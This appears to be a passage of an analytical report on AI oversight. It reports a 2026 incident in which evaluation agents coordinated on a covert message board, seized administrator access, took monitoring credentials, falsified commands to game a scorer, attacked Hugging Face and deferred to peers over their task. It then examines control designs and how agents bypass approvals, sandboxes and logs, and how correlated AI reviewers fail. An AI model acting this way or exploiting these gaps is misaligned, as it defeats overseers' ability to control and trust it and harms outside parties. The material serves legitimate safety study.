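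### The agents' message board

The message board was an accidental record, since OpenAI administered Artifactory but did not intend it to hold messages. Agents could post there with only the permissions for installing software packages. They wrote more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. They had little reason to hide what they were doing because they were writing for each other, not for the scorer.

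The board was less reliable about who had written what, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but only 429 messages, well under 1% of the total, were signed.

Wijk and colleagues largely solved this problem by comparing the board with the transcripts. They took 100 random messages and looked for the command that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity. An agent could have defeated this comparison only by falsifying both records consistently. The check would have been stronger if separate organizations had kept the two records, but OpenAI supplied both.

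The board is less certain as evidence because agents had opportunities to change it before OpenAI made the investigators' copy on 20 July. Agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory on the morning of 13 July, and other agents regained it on 19 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. They thought significant changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little to gain from them.

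The investigators had much less evidence about the first time agents controlled Artifactory. According to OpenAI, agents obtained administrator access on 26 June and used it until the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI preserved the old storage and switched to an empty replacement on 6 July. The investigators examined only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

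### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned an attacker action log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which the company explained that it had reconstructed these events, about 17,600 actions, from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used. It then compared them with its own platform logs.

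The outside machine was a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had taken it over as a base for the attack, so they fully controlled the machine that held the main record of their actions. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs while stopping the intrusion. The agents could have altered or deleted entries before then, and the total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

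Hugging Face's platform logs are a good check on the later actions, because a command that ran on one of its servers could leave traces in both places. They can confirm much less about the first two days, because the agents did not get into its production systems until 11 July. Daily totals in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, put 4,914 of the actions, about 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July.

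The agents also gained full control of at least one Hugging Face production server and might have been able to alter any logs stored there. Records kept outside the server, such as logs of network traffic, were safer. According to noze, Hugging Face used these outside records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

Hugging Face could not read all of its evidence at first, because the agents had encrypted much of the code and data they moved. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company identified after working out the encryption key. Even with a complete log, a company can therefore miss most of the evidence until it decrypts the contents.

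Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, so their number is also a poor measure of the damage. The actions did not show conclusively why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. They had an AI agent classify 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

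The two companies' records supported each other on the most important point, who had carried out the attack. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Neither company administered the other's records, so this match is stronger evidence than agreement between two logs at OpenAI would be.

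### Who read the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand.

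They called these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts.

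The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased OpenAI research model powered nearly all the others. Correlated failures were more likely because the reviewer had the same developer as every agent under review and was the same model as some of them.

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless description. The agent reading that transcript did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second reading agent suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behavior sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change. The investigators noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied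 to them, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI influenced the investigation in other ways. It set the dates, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the published report. It also provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate, though METR took no payment. The report is still much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone. Three outsiders examined over a thousand transcripts, asked for more data when they found gaps, and published a finding about falsified commands that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own.

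Hugging Face ended up using a more independent model for its analysis because the commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked the work, which contained real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers. GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer, Z.ai, whose models had no part in the attack. METR's investigators ran into similar safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI let them use the model without those safeguards.

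The investigators could have improved their review by having a model from another developer reread a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI treats its agents' reasoning as confidential and allowed only thirty direct excerpts in the report, so it might have refused to send transcripts to a competitor. But a downloadable model could have run inside OpenAI's systems. The investigators could then have personally read any transcripts on which that model and GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed.

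### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI's report shows that its staff had accurate warnings before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory for messages and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

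On 5 July, after Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and removed the agents' shared credential from new work. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were using another message board the next day. The company says its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

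The alerts were accurate and people had read them, so better log storage would not have changed these decisions. The responders saw a technical fault in one service, but the larger problem was that agents kept finding ways to work together and get past their restrictions. A reviewer who could stop the evaluations and had no stake in finishing them might have asked for a better explanation on 27 June.

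### Independent controls with shared keys

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". It also advised companies to assume that models may attack the controls themselves. Events on 19 July show how difficult this is to achieve:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool alerts staff to unusual activity |
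| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a credential storage service |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server that runs Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym |

The 956 secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The tool and Artifactory were separate products, but anyone who could read this service could get credentials for both. The agents took the sensor credentials more than two and a half hours after the alert, too late to suppress it. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them against the tool. If the agents had taken them a day earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the sensors, depending on what the credentials allowed.

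OpenAI stopped the evaluation and later removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. Its longer-term plan includes two separate layers of network isolation for risky work, sensors on the host machines, and network limits that the agents' systems cannot change. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

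OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but the estimate is OpenAI's own and was made with hindsight. Future agents may also be less open. The July agents falsified commands because they thought a scorer would check them, and agents that expect a monitor to read their reasoning could have a similar incentive to disguise it.

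The plan describes many new controls but does not say who will administer the agents' transcripts or the monitors' records. It also does not say where OpenAI will keep the credentials for its monitoring tools.

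## Two research systems that divide drafting, approval, execution and audit

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack leaves open who will administer its agents' transcripts. Researchers who built two experimental systems in 2026 had to settle that question because both systems depend on a record that the agent cannot change. One splits each action among four roles. The other, L3M, gives every agent limited authority that the agent cannot expand.

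### One deletion and four roles

Jing (2026) modelled the four-role system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* on imperial China, where separate departments drafted, reviewed and executed. Jing added an auditor as the fourth role.

Suppose an agent tries to free disk space by deleting an old cache file. The planner drafts a short script and submits it with a structured request that gives the operation ("delete") and the file's full path. The policy gate checks the request against a file of 17 rules, then allows it, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the system denies the request. If the gate allows the deletion, it issues an approval, which the executor checks before running the script.

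The system keeps an append-only log called the ledger. The deletion produces an entry for the gate's verdict, another for the execution, a receipt, and a final entry that closes the task. The auditor reads the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but plays no part in deciding whether an action runs.

The gate is an ordinary program, so the same request always gets the same verdict under the same rules. Structured requests are easier for it to check, because there are many ways to write one deletion as a shell command and the gate might not recognize them all. The system also accepts shell commands, and most of the attacks in Jing's tests used them.

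The gate would have stopped the full-disk agent from cutting log retention only if one of the 17 rules covered retention settings.

### Approving the exact bytes, once

An approval in Jing's system applies to one particular script. The gate computes a fingerprint of the script's contents, using the same kind of function that a hash chain uses, and the gate and executor both check it again before the script runs. If the agent has changed even one character since the approval, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses to run it.

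Jing's first version checked only the fingerprint of the request. An agent could get approval to delete the cache file, rewrite the script to delete something else, and run it under the old approval. Jing tested seven variants of this switch against a decoy file, and two deleted it. After the fix, none of the seven ran. Across the 31 benchmark cases that tampered with or misused approvals, adding the executor's own check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

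Checking a script's bytes does not stop an agent from running it twice. A script that deletes the oldest day of logs keeps the same contents, but each run deletes a different day, so thirty runs on one approval would destroy a month of records. Jing therefore made each approval usable once. An earlier version without this rule blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and the corrected version blocked all of them.

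An agent may still get a second approval for the same decision. If the connection drops after the script runs, the agent may not know that the deletion worked and may ask again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the outcome of an action uncertain in 10,152 runs. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of all runs and in 58.0% of those where the confirmation was lost. An issuer that tracks only which approvals have been used would have granted a new one each time.

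Xu and colleagues solve this by storing the person's original decision and the number of actions it permits, so a repeated request returns the existing approval instead of creating another. The tool that carries out the action must also recognize a retry, or a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second deletion. Their method blocked every repeat they tested, but it depends on a ledger that nobody can roll back. An agent that could remove entries from that ledger could make a used approval look unused, so administering the log would give it control over future actions as well as the evidence of past ones.

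### The benchmark and the sandbox

Jing tested eight versions of the system, from no controls at all to the full deployed design. The 313 test cases included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get around the rules, 31 cases involving approvals, and 32 faults such as a ledger that the system could not write to. Jing's main measure of successful attacks uses the 117 bypass attempts that could actually run. Five of the eight versions show how the result changed:

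| Version | Successful attacks (of 117) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
| Same, with the executor checking the script's bytes | 36 | 30.8% |
| Same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The last reduction came entirely from the sandbox, which was the only difference between the last two versions. The sandbox limits which files a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision. With four roles but no sandbox, almost a third of these attacks still got through, so a company that copied only the roles should not expect the 7.7% figure.

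Jing counted every "ask a person" verdict as though the agent had approved its own request. This is a sensible worst case for an unattended agent, but a careful human approver might do better. The 7.7% figure covers only attempts to get around the rules. On a separate measure, the deployed version wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations, a rate that matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases.

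The sandbox result in the table came from a model of the sandbox's behavior. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had some effect. That rate is close to the modeled one, but the model had expected five other attacks to work. A direct comparison is more convincing. Of 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox, 45 got through only without it, and none got through only with it.

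These runs also showed that the sandbox blocked the agent from writing to files outside its workspace on any drive, but blocked deletions only on the same drive as the workspace. One attack deleted a decoy file on another drive without producing an error. This gap matters for logs because administrators often keep them on a separate disk so that they can't fill up the main one. Under this sandbox, an agent might be unable to edit such a log but still able to delete it.

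The deployed version also wrongly refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%, though with so few tasks the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. (Jing first counted 11 refusals, but five of them came from an error in the model of the sandbox, which treated reads as writes.) The gate had allowed all six tasks because its list of permitted locations was wider than the sandbox's, so the executor tried to run them and the sandbox blocked them. Matching the two lists would at least let the gate refuse such tasks at the start.

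### Instructions alone

Jing also tested whether a written instruction could replace these controls. Three models were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 of the cases five times each.

| Control | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Ordinary tasks that did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| Instruction to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
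| Instruction to GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |
| Four roles with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The comparison is rough, because the models judged a sample of the cases and the four-role system was tested on all of them. It also overstates how often the models disobeyed. A model that stopped to ask for confirmation was following its instruction, but Jing counted the action as carried out, assuming nobody was there to say no. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls and still scored 100%.

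The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Even with the settings that should make answers most repeatable, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A company that tested such an instruction once could easily get a misleading result.

### Losing records without tampering

When the system handled one action at a time, its ledger was complete. When Jing had several programs write to the ledger at once, it lost 9.66% of entries with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, even though nobody had attacked it.

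Two programs that finish at the same moment can corrupt the ledger. Both find that it ends at entry 500, and both write entry 501 in the same place. Either one entry overwrites the other, or the two run together into a line that no program can read. Jing found 12 such lines. The software skipped them without a warning, so a reviewer would not have known anything was missing.

A complete account of one action needs four entries, so the losses add up. If each entry has a 9.66% chance of disappearing, independently of the rest, about 67% of actions keep all four. At 31.32%, about 22% do. Real losses may cluster, which would leave more actions with a full account and others with no entries.

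A missing ledger entry may also weaken the controls themselves. When the executor uses an approval, it records the use in the ledger, and the system checks the ledger before accepting an approval. If that entry disappears, the system could accept the same approval twice.

Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets only one program write at a time and makes it wait until the entry is safely on disk. With the lock, the system lost nothing in five repetitions with up to eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which seems worthwhile when the alternative is losing up to a third of the record. But a lock makes every writer wait its turn, and eight writers is far fewer than the roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board at OpenAI.

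*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports that tamper-evident loggers often drop large volumes of entries under heavy load. An attacker could also cause such losses deliberately by flooding the system with events, a problem that Shah and Kathrotia's *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) leaves open in its own audit design. A hash chain would not reveal the missing entries, because it covers only those that reached the log. The executor could instead number each action before sending it to the ledger, so that a gap in the numbers would show that an entry is missing.

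A ledger also becomes slower to search as it grows. Finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds at 50,000 entries, a size Jing expects a system making a few hundred decisions a day to reach within a month or two. Searching from the end of the file cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. An administrator might reasonably trim the ledger to speed up the gate, and an agent with that job could destroy evidence without meaning to, as the agent that cleared the full disk did.

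The gate can protect the record by refusing to act when it cannot log. Jing's fault tests included both logging failures and other faults, and the system correctly refused to act in 87.5% of the tests.

### What the agent must not reach

Jing assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the ledger. Shah and Kathrotia make the same assumption about their audit store and exclude any operator who can rewrite it. This is reasonable for an agent that edits code in one folder. But an agent that administers the machine might be able to stop the gate, add a rule that allows its own request, or delete the ledger, and we could then learn very little from Jing's attack figures.

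An accident during the tests shows how much depends on the sandbox. In a first attempt to run the attacks without the sandbox, two reached the live copy of the system and deleted a protected file. Jing noticed, restored the file and excluded attacks of that kind from the next attempt. The sandbox keeps the agent away from the controls, so whoever configures it can affect the outcome as much as the gate does, but none of the four roles includes configuring it.

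The tests also omit collusion between agents, including agents approving each other's requests. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested the system on a single Windows computer for at most 24 hours at a time. Jing found four defects in the software by running the benchmark and none by reviewing the design, so someone else's benchmark might well find more. One of the four made the system look safer, because a programming error caused it to reject every request of certain types.

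### L3M's rules on granting authority

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) rely less on judging each action and more on limiting what an agent can attempt. The Amazon team built the system to run many agents at once. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, which let them prove that some of the system's rules hold in the code that runs.

Authority in L3M starts with a person, who writes a grant for the first agent. The grant lists permissions, such as which folders the agent may change and which websites it may contact. No agent can issue a grant to itself, but an agent can start other agents, called its children, if their grants fit within its own. If an agent may contact two websites and requests a child that can contact three, L3M refuses the request instead of trimming it.

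An agent that starts a child agent lends it some of its own remaining model calls, so starting more agents does not increase the total. For example, an agent with 100 calls left that lends 60 to a child has 40 for itself.

L3M turns each permission into a token that a tool needs before it can act. These tokens are values inside the program that other code cannot create, unlike the Railway token that PocketOS's agent found in a file. An agent with no permission to use the network doesn't see any network tools, so it would lack the means to send data out even if a malicious web page persuaded it to try.

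Outside credentials remain a weak point. If a person gives an agent an AWS credential, AWS controls what that credential can do. The proofs cover individual checks but do not show that a whole session is safe. They also depend on Linux, Git and other software working correctly.

### Writing code and running it

An agent that can both write a program and run it can do anything the program can do, so L3M tries to separate writing from running. In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, a file of commands for building software. Only a person can approve the file. L3M stores a fingerprint of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and any edit cancels the approval.

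This is close to Jing's rule about exact bytes, but the approval lasts until the contents change. That suits builds, which a team may run fifty times a day, better than it suits deletions. If a person approved a command that deleted the oldest day of logs, an agent could keep running it for as long as its grant gave it access to them.

A larger build can use two agents, a builder and a runner. The builder downloads public packages before it has access to any private code, then compiles the code with no network connection. The runner receives the finished program, which it can't change, and can write only to a new output folder. A compromised builder may produce a malicious program but has no authority to run it.

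The separation is imperfect because compiling can itself run code, so the builder still needs a sandbox. The runner might also execute the malicious program after receiving it. The runner's restrictions would limit the damage, but somebody would have to inspect the program beforehand to stop it from running.

### Enforced rules and optional patterns

L3M enforces some of these divisions for every agent and leaves others to whoever sets up the agents.

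| Division of duties | Enforced or optional |
|---|---|
| Only a person can write the first grant | Enforced |
| An agent cannot widen its own grant or give a child more than it has | Enforced |
| Only a person can approve a Makefile that an agent wrote freely | Enforced |
| Only a person can publish the standing instructions that agents share | Enforced |
| The agent that writes a message to another group of agents cannot deliver it | Enforced |
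| A second model reviews risky calls | On by default, but a person can turn it off |
| Different agents build and run a program | Optional |
| Different agents hold private files and network access | Optional |
| An agent with no permissions reads untrusted web pages for another agent | Optional |

The introduction to *L3M* presents separating private data from network access as a general principle, but L3M allows a person to give one agent both. Its strongest guarantees therefore concern how authority passes from one agent to another, and it offers much less protection when a person writes a careless first grant.

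A permission called "wild", which matters most for infrastructure work, gives an agent a command line with no sandbox. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's own grant and L3M's ledger of grants are then "one unsandboxed shell call away". Only the review of risky calls still protects them. An agent that repairs servers may need this kind of access, so a company should keep L3M's records on a machine that its infrastructure agents don't administer.

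### What the L3M team tested

The team measured how much work agents could do under these limits by giving them 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts at each. All the agents used Claude Opus 5. The score is the share of tasks an agent solved at least once.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a sandboxed command line, no review | 41.7% |
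| L3M with only tools that are reversible or limited in advance | 27.0% |

The team calls the result promising because the restricted agents solved about two-thirds as many tasks as those with a command line. The drop in successful attempts was larger, from 34 to 18. Even with a command line, L3M trails Claude Code by a wide margin, which the team attributes to a lack of tuning.

Review by a second model had no clear effect on the number of tasks solved, but it added roughly 85% more model calls. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, eventually judged about 90% of command-line calls safe. About 2.4% ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person. The tasks were ordinary, so the results don't measure how often the reviewer would catch a harmful command.

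L3M's tests included no attacks, while Jing's evidence comes from many attacks and includes no proofs. L3M's proofs are stronger evidence on the narrow points they cover, such as whether a child can start with more authority than its parent. But Jing's results are a reason to test L3M with attacks as well, since the deletion gap came to light only when Jing ran commands against the real sandbox.

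### Who administers the record

Both systems take the job of writing the record away from the agent, but they organize the rest of log administration differently.

| | Jing's system | L3M |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the record | One shared ledger | A separate log for each agent, in a shared Git repository |
| Who writes it | Mainly the gate and the executor | L3M's own code, with one writer for each agent |
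| Who reviews it | An auditor, on a schedule | No fixed reviewer, though an agent can read its descendants' logs |
| Who could still alter it | Whoever administers the machine or the sandbox | Whoever administers the machine, or an agent with the wild permission |

In L3M, only one process writes to the log. Other parts of the program put their events in a queue, and that process adds them in order, which avoids the collisions that made Jing's ledger lose up to a third of its entries. The process also saves the entry for an action before the action starts, so if the machine crashes halfway through a deletion, the log will at least record that the agent had asked for it, though perhaps not whether it finished.

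Jing's design handles review better because reading the ledger is somebody's job. In L3M, the natural reader is the parent agent, which set the child's task and may run on the same model. A company could assign a person to read the logs instead, but L3M does not require it.

Both records are safe only while the agent has no control over the machine that stores them. Since L3M's logs are ordinary Git data, an outside auditor could fetch a copy every few minutes and compare it with later versions. Jing's ledger is a plain file, so the executor could also send each entry to a locked archive. Neither design requires an outside copy, and a company whose agents run the servers would have to add one.

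## Tests of whether a second AI agent can count as the second person

In L3M, a second model reviews the agents' risky calls, and in the Amazon team's tests both models came from Anthropic. A company might want to count such a reviewer as the second person in two-person control, because it costs little and answers within seconds at any hour. NIST's controls appear to require two humans for the strictest approvals, but NIST wrote them with employees in mind. Whether an agent could do the job depends on what the second person contributes.

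### What the second person contributes

Two-person control relies on four assumptions about people. They have separate interests, so a clerk who wants to steal has to persuade or pay a colleague. They have separate knowledge, so the colleague may know that a customer is still asking about the files someone wants to delete. They are personally liable and could lose their jobs or go to prison for approving a theft. Finally, the colleague might refuse, which may deter the first person from asking.

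People often don't meet these assumptions. Colleagues can be friends, learn the same bad habits, or sign requests at the end of the day without checking them. The table shows how well the assumptions hold for pairs of AI agents.

| Assumption | Two copies of one model | Two models from one company | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interests | Only as far as their instructions differ | Slightly more, but their training probably overlaps | More likely, though one customer may instruct both |
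| Separate knowledge | Only if they can see different evidence | Partly | Partly, since much of their training data may be the same |
| Personal liability | No | No | No |
| Some chance of refusal | Yes, though partly by luck | Yes | Yes |

The threat of being switched off might not deter an agent from approving something harmful. Wijk and colleagues found that, during the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help other agents.

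Copies of a model can at least disagree, since each model in Jing's tests often gave inconsistent answers to the same case. But an agent can easily get around a refusal that comes from chance by asking again. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of approving a harmful request each time, an agent that asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it approved. A refusal therefore has to stand until someone other than the requesting agent overturns it.

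### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers review every request, and a harmful one goes ahead only if both approve it. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of missing a harmful request, the chance that both miss it is:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the chance that both fail if their mistakes are unrelated. The second part is the extra risk from mistakes they share. The correlation r is 0 when their failures are independent and 1 when they always fail together. (It can reach 1 only if both fail equally often.)

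If two checkers each miss 5% of problems and their misses are independent, both will miss the same problem 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. A correlation of 0.6 between their misses adds 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 2.85 percentage points, which brings the total to 3.1%.

| Correlation r | Both checkers miss | Harmful requests that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 168 |
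| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

One checker alone would let through 500 of the 10,000. An independent second checker would catch 475 of those, but one with an r of 0.6 would catch only 190. The correlated checker is still worth having if it costs little to run, but a company that assumed independence would underestimate its risk by a factor of about 12.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

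Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. The method is most reliable if the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Once a program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted reference program's.

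Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. These mistakes appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people who work alone still make mistakes in the same places.

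Knight and Leveson warned that their result covered one small program and did not show that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

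Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. When agents review changes, the company's written policy serves as the specification. If the policy only says to keep logs "as long as necessary", an operator and a reviewer may both decide that 30 days is enough.

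### Language models that share mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Among 349 models tested on a second set of 12,032 questions, pairs that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

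After adjusting for accuracy and some other features, models from the same company matched more often by only about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Switching to a good model from another company might therefore add less independence than a buyer would expect.

Kim and colleagues' 60% figure is the share of matching answers among questions that both models got wrong. It differs from r in the formula, which depends on how often both models are wrong. The relevant measure for an approval is r, because the only wrong answer to a harmful request is to approve it.

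A reviewer may also be too generous to an agent that makes similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

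Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it caused the generous marks.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r directly on newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from one dataset, they were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 pairs from a second dataset, they were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. The 3.1% in the worked example is therefore realistic for checkers of this kind, if their errors on approvals are as strongly correlated.

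Using models from different companies made little difference. Among six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Adding judges did not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent.

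The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small models that anyone can download. This makes a small model look like a good second checker, but the small ones were wrong 34% of the time. The formula gives these results for a first checker that is wrong 8% of the time, assuming that each checker errs equally often on harmful and harmless requests:

| Second checker | Harmful requests that both approve | Harmless requests that at least one refuses |
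|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (8% wrong, r = 0.56) | 4.8% | 11% |
| Small model (34% wrong, r = 0.07) | 3.6% | 38% |
| Coin toss (50% wrong, r = 0) | 4.0% | 54% |

A coin toss would stop more harmful requests than a second leading model, because it would block half of all requests. A company comparing checkers therefore has to count wrongful refusals as well as harmful approvals.

Tests that resemble agents' work more closely gave better results. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks. If the coding figure means that two checkers shared about a fifth of the errors either made, then two checkers that were each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong about 1.7% of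 the time (an r of about 0.3). That is much better than 3.1%, but still almost seven times the rate for independent checkers.

### From test questions to retention settings

None of these studies tested models on approving infrastructure changes. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but the alert in the full-disk example gave no hint that anyone might still need the old logs. Two reviewers who saw only the alert could both miss the problem even if their errors on test questions were unrelated. If one of them could also read customer complaints, the pair might do better than the test results suggest.

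In most of these tests the models answered separately, but a reviewer of changes usually sees the requesting agent's explanation, which could persuade it to repeat the agent's mistake. Attackers can also look for requests that both reviewers will miss.

The tests show that different model names, or even different company names, are weak evidence that two checkers are independent. A company that wants better evidence could plant harmful requests and count how many get past both checkers. If the true rate of such misses were 3.1%, the chance that none of 100 planted requests got through would be about 4%, so a clean result would be good evidence that the pair's rate was lower than 3.1%.

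Showing that the rate was as low as 0.25% would take about 1,200 planted requests with no failures. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that life-critical systems need failure rates so low that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures. A retention setting doesn't need that level of reliability, but a company should still be cautious about claims based on a few dozen tests.

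### Peer consent among the OpenAI agents

The July incident gives some evidence of how agents treat each other's approval outside a test of judgement. One agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Wijk and colleagues' rough classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 were following an assignment or division of labor and 21 wanted to help their peers. Almost all also wanted information about the scorer, so peer influence was rarely their only reason.

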